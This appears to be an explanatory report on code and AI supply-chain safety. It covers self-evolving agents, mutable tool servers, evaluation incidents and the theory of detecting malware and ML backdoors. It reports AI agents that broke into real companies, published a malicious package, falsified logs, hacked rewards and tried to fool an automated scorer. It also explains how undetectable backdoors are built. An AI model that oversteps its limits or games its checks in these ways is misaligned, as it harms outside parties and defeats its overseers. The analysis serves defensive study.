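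The unused code belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It relied on a counter to stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether the unused code could still stop. In 2012 the firm wrote a new feature to replace that code and reused its "on" switch. A technician copied the new version to seven of the program's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened, the switch activated the old code there, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when customers' orders had been filled.

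Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. They had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, but the emails were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The code at Knight lay dormant for years until something triggered it, much like a backdoor, but nobody had meant it to do harm, so a search for malicious code would have found nothing. People had made every change to Knight's software, whereas some AI agents now make such changes on their own during ordinary work.

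### Four parts that an agent can change

A *self-evolving agent* alters its own model, memory, tools or procedures while in use. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if feedback guides the changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each one. Saving every conversation is not enough to meet this definition.

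Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent as *θ* = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*), which stands for its model, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow is the sequence of steps by which the agent, or a team of agents, does a job. After each task, the agent becomes

*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

where *τ* is the record of what it did and *r* is the feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. Developers design *f* to improve performance on later tasks. Nothing in the formula requires *θ*′ to be as safe as *θ*, and the researchers tested whether it was for each of the four parts.

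In tests of Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them, every model responded less safely to harmful requests after training itself. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run that was checked every ten steps. Extra safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A different agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

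Memory can similarly weaken an agent's refusals while the model stays the same. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of software repairs and saved notes on strategies that worked. With the notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

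An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved stably until it granted an unreasonable refund between the 50th and 60th rounds and received a high rating. It then began to hand out refunds to get good ratings. In a medical example, a model with a history of successfully reassuring patients suggested deep breathing to a gunshot victim. Models given such histories acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for these 40 cases themselves, so the figure measures how easily models pick up a shortcut, not how often one would arise in practice.

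To test tools, the researchers had agents write a tool for one task and then gave them a similar task in which a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, 65.5% of the trials ended unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. About half the failures came from a flaw in the tool and half from careless use of a sound one. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then later used it on medical records and left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. These trials show how an agent can repeat an early mistake where it does more harm. They do not show agents becoming less safe over time, since the first tool was often flawed from the start.

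Agents were also bad at judging whether other people's tools were safe. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

The last test used an automated search to improve an agent's workflow for programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. It refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, although nothing about it looked dangerous. The original workflow was not very safe either, refusing 36.3%. The step that chose between answers tended to select detailed ones, and in one example it selected working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

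None of this required harmful training material. The coding agent's notes came from ordinary software repairs, and the self-trained models became less safe even when their data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite further work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on the web and when controlling a physical or simulated body. They suggest this may happen because an agent keeps a change that worked on one task, although that success is no evidence that the change is acceptable everywhere else. For example, a refund may be the right response to one complaint but a bad general policy.

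### Why approval before release is not enough

A developer who tests an agent before release approves one version of its model, memory, tools and workflow. That approval remains useful if the agent never changes. Lin and colleagues point out that such an agent's weights and tools give defenders a fixed reference, and that a restart clears the effects of a bad session. A self-evolving agent is supposed to depart from the approved version, so a difference between the two is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong. Its safety checks may also change if it can rewrite them.

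Testing again after release helps, but the timing matters. In the refund experiment, tests at the start and after 50 rounds would have found nothing unusual, but the agent was unsafe by round 60. The self-trained models, by contrast, declined slowly, so comparing each version with the previous one might show only a small drop. Testers would have to compare each version with the original.

Undoing a bad change can also be difficult. By the time someone finds the memory that caused it, the agent may have turned that memory into a general rule or a new tool, and deleting the memory won't remove the rule or tool. An attacker can plant such a rule, but in these experiments the agents formed theirs on their own.

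### Tool servers that change behind the same name

An agent that never alters itself can still behave differently when someone else changes a tool it uses. Many agents connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anyone can list a server in the protocol's public registry, and an agent's user can then install it by name.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the description or destination while the identifiers stayed the same. The most worrying were the 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol does not notify people who have already installed a server when this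 happens.

Most of these changes are probably innocent. Rewriting a description counts as a change, and 36.4% of the servers had their descriptions rewritten. Kraishan does not claim that the 370 moves were malicious, since a developer may have switched hosting companies. But neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. If the moves are independent of one another, an agent that uses ten typical servers from this group has about a one-in-three chance that at least one has moved at some point in its recorded history.

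The registry also has no record of what each server's tools do. A developer could replace a function that reads files with one that deletes them, and the registry would not show it. The census could therefore count only changes in what servers advertised, and the number of servers whose functions changed is unknown. Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of the first release, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day.

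Servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of being flagged for a serious security weakness in an automated scan. However, only 56% of a sample of the scan's findings held up when Kraishan checked them by hand, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. Kraishan recommends that registries record tool definitions and that software ask users for permission again before following a server to a new host.

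### Claude models that attacked real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic did not tell the models which systems were off limits. It had also turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as developers usually do when measuring a model's full ability.

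| Model | What it did | How it interpreted signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had examined this case only briefly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
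| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realized it was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and used a login that it collected | Kept describing the internet as simulated |

Mythos 5 found a document in the test that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name, as an attacker might do with a package name that language models invent. It reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all.

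The model spent most of the session creating a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with and tried to find money to pay for one, before finding a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically examine new packages. One of these systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

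PyPI removed the package within about an hour, and the session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another package. The break-ins went unnoticed for much longer. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

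Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had received false information about their surroundings and had acted on it. In September the company withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

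To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic paused replays of the incident and asked whether real systems might be affected, the model usually agreed around the time it decided to publish the package, but hardly ever by the time it did so.

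Anthropic also ran a new automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, on the records of the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the same reasoning, that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the case.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, whereas each Claude model had worked alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a given program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag, and its instructions prohibited other methods. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact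 with one another or the internet.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to disguise the cheating. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. In about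 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had falsified a command or result in the log, apparently as a trial.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but it never became part of the released software.

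The agents left behind material that was hard to remove. Other OpenAI agents had begun exchanging notes through the package store during training in May, and in late June some had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July, closed the known routes and resumed testing two days later. A new message board appeared the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator rights. The files, like Knight's old code, were harmless until something used them, and no program had to keep running in between.

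OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down 311 storage areas they had used for messages and began to rebuild the affected systems. It also stopped using the research model that had led the attack and locked away its weights. Cleaning the servers could not fix the whole problem, because part of it was in the model itself. OpenAI attributes this part to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During training, the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting around the limits of its environment, and it did so more often as training went on.

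OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks, the model's unusual persistence and the influence of messages from other agents. It describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' motive to understand the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and that nearly all their deception was aimed at the automated scorer.

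METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and did not investigate how training had produced the behavior. The team had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes interpreted what they read too charitably. The broad sequence of events is well supported, because METR and OpenAI agree on it, but conclusions about motives are less certain.

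There is no sign that these agents rewrote their own models during the attack. Chen and colleagues still consider the incident relevant to self-evolving agents because information took on new roles as it moved. For example, one agent's note could become another's instruction, and a leftover file could become a key.

### Were these just configuration failures?

Some security specialists put most of the blame on the people who ran the tests. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first disclosure. Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environment would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June, almost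 two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

Clearer instructions might also have helped. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came just before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

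But the effect of Anthropic's reminder faded quickly. When it came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. Evidence about the surroundings had even less influence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system made it more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, which it did in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

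These results are hard to explain by configuration alone. Mythos 5 continued despite having plenty of information that could have led it to stop, which Knight's program lacked. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 under the same conditions. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

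The OpenAI case fits the configuration view even less well. The agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, not a connection that someone had left open. Their instructions had told them which method to use, and many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, again without the usual filters. The model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Better isolation would have kept it away from other people's systems, but a mistaken belief that the internet was out of reach cannot explain what it did.

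## What program analysis can and cannot prove

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful before it runs. Such a tool would avoid the weaknesses of tests, which can miss a rare trigger, and of monitors, which can accept an agent's bad reasoning. The proofs don't rule out tools that judge some programs correctly.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

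Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a procedure could tell a virus from any other program by examining its code. Suppose a perfect procedure *D* exists. It takes any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program infects other programs and "clean" if it doesn't. Anyone could then write a program with these instructions:

1. Run *D* on this program.
2. If the result is "clean", infect another program.
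3. If the result is "virus", stop.

If *D* returns "clean", the program spreads, so it is a virus. If *D* returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. *D* is wrong in both cases, so no *D* can be right about every program. Improving *D* does not help, because someone can write the same three-line program using the improved version.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same result from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program *P*, one can write a second program that runs *P*, confining any file changes it makes to a temporary copy, and then infects a real file once *P* stops. This second program is a virus exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect virus detector could decide whether any program stops, and therefore cannot exist.

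Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behavior for every program, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Such questions include whether a program will delete a file or send out a password. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which are still easy to answer.

Even if an analysis could always determine whether a program is a virus by Cohen's definition, it would not show whether the program is harmful. By that definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the user chose to install.

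### Known viruses that are hard to recognize

Cohen also pointed out that a scanner can be written for any particular virus, for example one that looks for a line that every copy contains. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes an exception, a virus in which the result of a small subroutine determines whether a copy spreads. Each new copy gets a randomly written subroutine. For any detector, there is a possible copy whose subroutine runs that detector on the copy itself, which leads to the same contradiction that Cohen found.

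Cohen showed that every detector fails on some virus. Chess and White later showed that there is a single virus that no detector can recognize without error, even if analysts have a sample and understand it completely. A detector could catch every copy by flagging anything that looks like the virus, but it would also flag some programs that never spread. They did not think these false alarms mattered much in practice, since those programs are unlikely to be on anyone's computer.

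Spinellis (2003) considered an easier task, recognizing copies of a known virus of limited length. A correct procedure exists, but it may take far too long. In his example, the virus carries a logic formula, such as "(*A* or *B*) and not *A*", which is true when *A* is false and *B* is true. Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true.

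To decide whether a file marked "true" is a genuine descendant of the original virus, a detector must determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Spinellis then showed that a scanner can avoid this problem by flagging every file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the file has recorded. This takes only time proportional to the file's length, and the false alarms would be files that the virus could never have produced.

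He was more worried that mutation would leave scanners with very short patterns to look for. A random 4-byte pattern would turn up about four times by chance on an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files.

### What the proofs leave open

All these proofs concern detectors that must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. A detector that may also return "unknown" can do so for Cohen's program without being wrong, whatever the program does. A registry could refuse every package that its detector could not prove clean, but it would also turn away some clean ones. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses.

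Another option is to restrict the language. If a language has no unlimited loops, every program written in it stops, so Turing's problem does not arise. Linux similarly restricts eBPF programs, which users can load into the core of the operating system. A checker rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

Real computers also have finite memory, so a program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, an analyst could wait to see which happens, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹'⁰⁷² possible states, a number with 39,457 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

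Analysis matters less if the program cannot do the harm. If a date formatter runs without access to files or the network, its users don't need to know whether it would otherwise steal passwords.

### Programs that come with a proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a single procedure that works for every program. A proof has to cover only one program, and the programmer can write that program to make the proof easier. Checking a proof is mechanical even if finding it takes ingenuity, since each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The programmer can therefore deliver the proof with the program, and the user needs to trust only a small checker.

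A proof covers every possible input, including a secret trigger that random tests would almost certainly miss. A useful specification for the date formatter would require it to always return text and never open a file or network connection. A version that stole publishing tokens would violate this specification, so no valid proof could exist for it.

The specification still has to require the right behavior. If it required only that a login program accept every correct password, Thompson's altered login program would pass, because it accepted correct passwords as well as his secret one. The specification must also require the program to reject everything else.

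A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully and that the processor works as described. The 2009 proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covered about 8,700 lines of C and made both assumptions. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Hardware remains a weak point. The Spectre attacks of 2018 read secret data through timing effects in processors, which proofs about programs usually leave out.

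The proof for the seL4 kernel was about 200,000 lines long, and the work needed for such proofs once limited verification to small, critical programs. Language models can now write a program and its proof together, and the proof checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. This makes verification one of the few ways to accept code from an untrusted model. But if the model also writes the specification, it may prove a property that is true but useless. For example, if the specification only requires a program's output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A person still has to read the specification to check it, and nobody has a complete one for something as complicated as a web browser. Most of the software that AI agents wrote in 2026 came with no proof.

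### Backdoors that cryptography hides

Nobody has a complete specification for a language model. Even the narrower task of checking a model for a backdoor is infeasible for some models, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

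One version works for any classifier but assumes that the auditor can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The XZ backdoor protected its trigger in a similar way. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the signature check but still could not produce a trigger. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

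Two other versions stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but they apply only to simple networks. One of these networks makes its decision from the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

where *x* is the input. Training chooses the weights *w*, while the lists of numbers *g* are random and stay fixed. The attacker picks each *g* so that adding a secret key to *x* changes *g*·*x* by about a half plus some whole number. Every cosine then changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The company can use the bank's data and follow the prescribed training method exactly, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers.

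Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The version for another simple network, built from units called ReLUs, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is finding a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones.

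The lattice version has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Second, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

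### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models, using a form of obfuscation that hides how a program works while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that models without a backdoor would also have to contain obfuscated code.

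*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ordinary image classifiers that alters some of the weights and adds random noise to hide the changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across the study's tests. The paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, so someone with the original weights would still see that they had changed. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

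Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor is better hidden, because even unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the altered model from an honest one. The method works on deep networks with a fixed, random first layer and some other restrictions. The attacker knows a secret change that barely affects the model's output when added to any input, so two quite different inputs can produce nearly the same output. Nobody without the secret can find such a change efficiently. Even an exhaustive search that found one would not show that somebody had planted it, because honest models allow such changes too.

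| Backdoor | Models | What the auditor can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | Simple networks with random features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | Simple networks with random features | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |
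| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Weights | Secure obfuscation is possible |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Finding a sparse pattern in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Weights | None for hiding it; lattice problems keep others from using it |

AI models have begun to test some of these assumptions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from unreleased Claude models. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that one describes a faster quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack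 would matter only if quantum computers at least as large as the Earth existed. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure. The 2022 backdoor relies on lattices in general, so these results probably do not weaken it.

In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but not in the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. If one signature method is broken, an attacker can build the signature-based backdoor with another.

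### Backdoors that come only from poisoned data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. To plant the backdoor, the attacker must get the model to learn the trigger rule from labeled examples, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

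Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fit this result. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when the rule depended on a random key in a way that made it as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which are hard to get while it is dormant. The proof is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, and Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that hides a key this way.

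### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer can try to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that further training can fail to do this, because an attacker can build any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. The customer could instead demand proof that the company ran the agreed training method, but this would help only if the customer also controlled the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only those numbers.

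The 2022 paper also proposed averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered versions of an input. This works if the attacker's changes are small compared with the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can prepare larger changes, or make the model give wrong answers for everything near a chosen input.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way around this for some tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with totals that wrap around as on a clock, and gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then has it add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. The attacker may have prepared a wrong answer for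 *x* + *y*, but cannot predict which questions the program will receive.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a pattern that lets the user combine answers to random questions into the answer to the original question. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Writing secure software has no known pattern like this, so the method can't yet clean a coding agent.

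## How well people and tools find malicious code in practice

Nobody can prove most software harmless, so defenders rely on fallible people and tools to check an enormous amount of code. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) report in *Original Sin of npm* that the npm registry held 3.95 million packages in 36.4 million versions on 5 September 2023. Guo and colleagues give a lower figure, 3.57 million packages, for July 2025. The 2023 count probably includes packages that no longer exist. When Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million names from it, more than a quarter were missing from the live registry or were only stubs left in place of old packages.

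Of the remaining packages, 61% depended on at least one other. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an average npm package relies on 79 others. If each of those released a new version once a month, checking every release would mean reading two or three a day.

Agents also write a growing share of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 software projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30% of the company's code, and Google said a year later that AI wrote 75% of its new code, according to news reports cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió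 más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or explain how much of the code is used without human changes. The companies' percentages may therefore not measure the same thing.

For reviewers, the volume of code matters more than the percentage. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Someone who needed ten minutes to read one engineer's daily output in 2024 would now need more than seven and a half hours. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, but Claude also does some of the reviewing.

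### The load on volunteer maintainers

Companies can pay people to review code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. According to a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarized in Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026), AI has made code easy to write and submit, but a person must still judge it. Money to pay reviewers is unevenly spread. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer work and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million.

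Outsiders usually contribute through a *pull request*, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output, or "slop", rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted these changes and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed that they had used AI. Most maintainers gave no reason for their decision, and the reasons given ranged from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. The count depends on maintainers labeling what they reject, so the decline since May could mean that there is less slop or that maintainers have stopped labeling it.

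A Linux Foundation survey found that the problem is worst in the largest projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Burnout is also a security risk, since an exhausted maintainer may welcome a helpful stranger, as the maintainer of XZ Utils did. GitHub has responded by letting projects restrict who can open pull requests, since February, and how many an outsider can have open, since June (*What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026). These limits reduce the volume, but an attacker willing to spend two years making useful contributions can easily stay within them.

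Projects increasingly use AI agents to review code as well. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Reviews led to related changes more often when people reviewed other people's code than when the conversation involved an agent. The agents' comments may have been less useful, or people may have taken them less seriously.

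### Whether people notice a backdoor

Reviewers can miss a backdoor even when they are looking at the file that contains it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in the ordinary program code that defines how two AI models process text and images. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file. Fourteen machine learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, received a clean and a backdoored version of each file. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred and were not told that anything might be wrong.

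Eight of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored version of one file, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found one of the two backdoors, and several others picked out harmless code instead.

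The group was small and had only 20 minutes for four files, so a careful audit would probably do better, but an auditor would first have to find the right files among thousands. Accidental flaws in public code also tend to stay unfixed for a long time. Robinson and colleagues found that an average of four years and 11 months passed between an npm package's first vulnerable release and the fix.

Specialists with good tools work much faster. Guo and colleagues had three experts check 7,787 packages from existing collections of npm malware, reading only the passages that two scanners had flagged. This took about 287 hours in total, or 2.2 minutes per package. The experts concluded that 1,367 of the packages, almost 18%, were not malicious, so even collections of known malware contain many mistakes.

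At that speed, checking all 36.4 million npm versions from 2023 would take about 1.3 million hours, or roughly 670 years of full-time work. The experts would also miss anything the scanners didn't flag.

### Eleven detectors for npm packages

Guo and colleagues tested 11 automated detectors on the 6,420 confirmed malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. Depending on the detector, they flagged 44% to 99% of the malicious packages (*recall*), and 50% to nearly 100% of the packages they flagged were malicious (*precision*).

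The researchers attribute this spread to the difference between what code can do and what it is meant to do. Malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. A function that starts another program, for example, can run a build tool or give an attacker control of the computer. The detectors differ in how much evidence of bad intent they require before flagging a package.

| Detector | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
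|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any use of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious install scripts and links, or private data flowing to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
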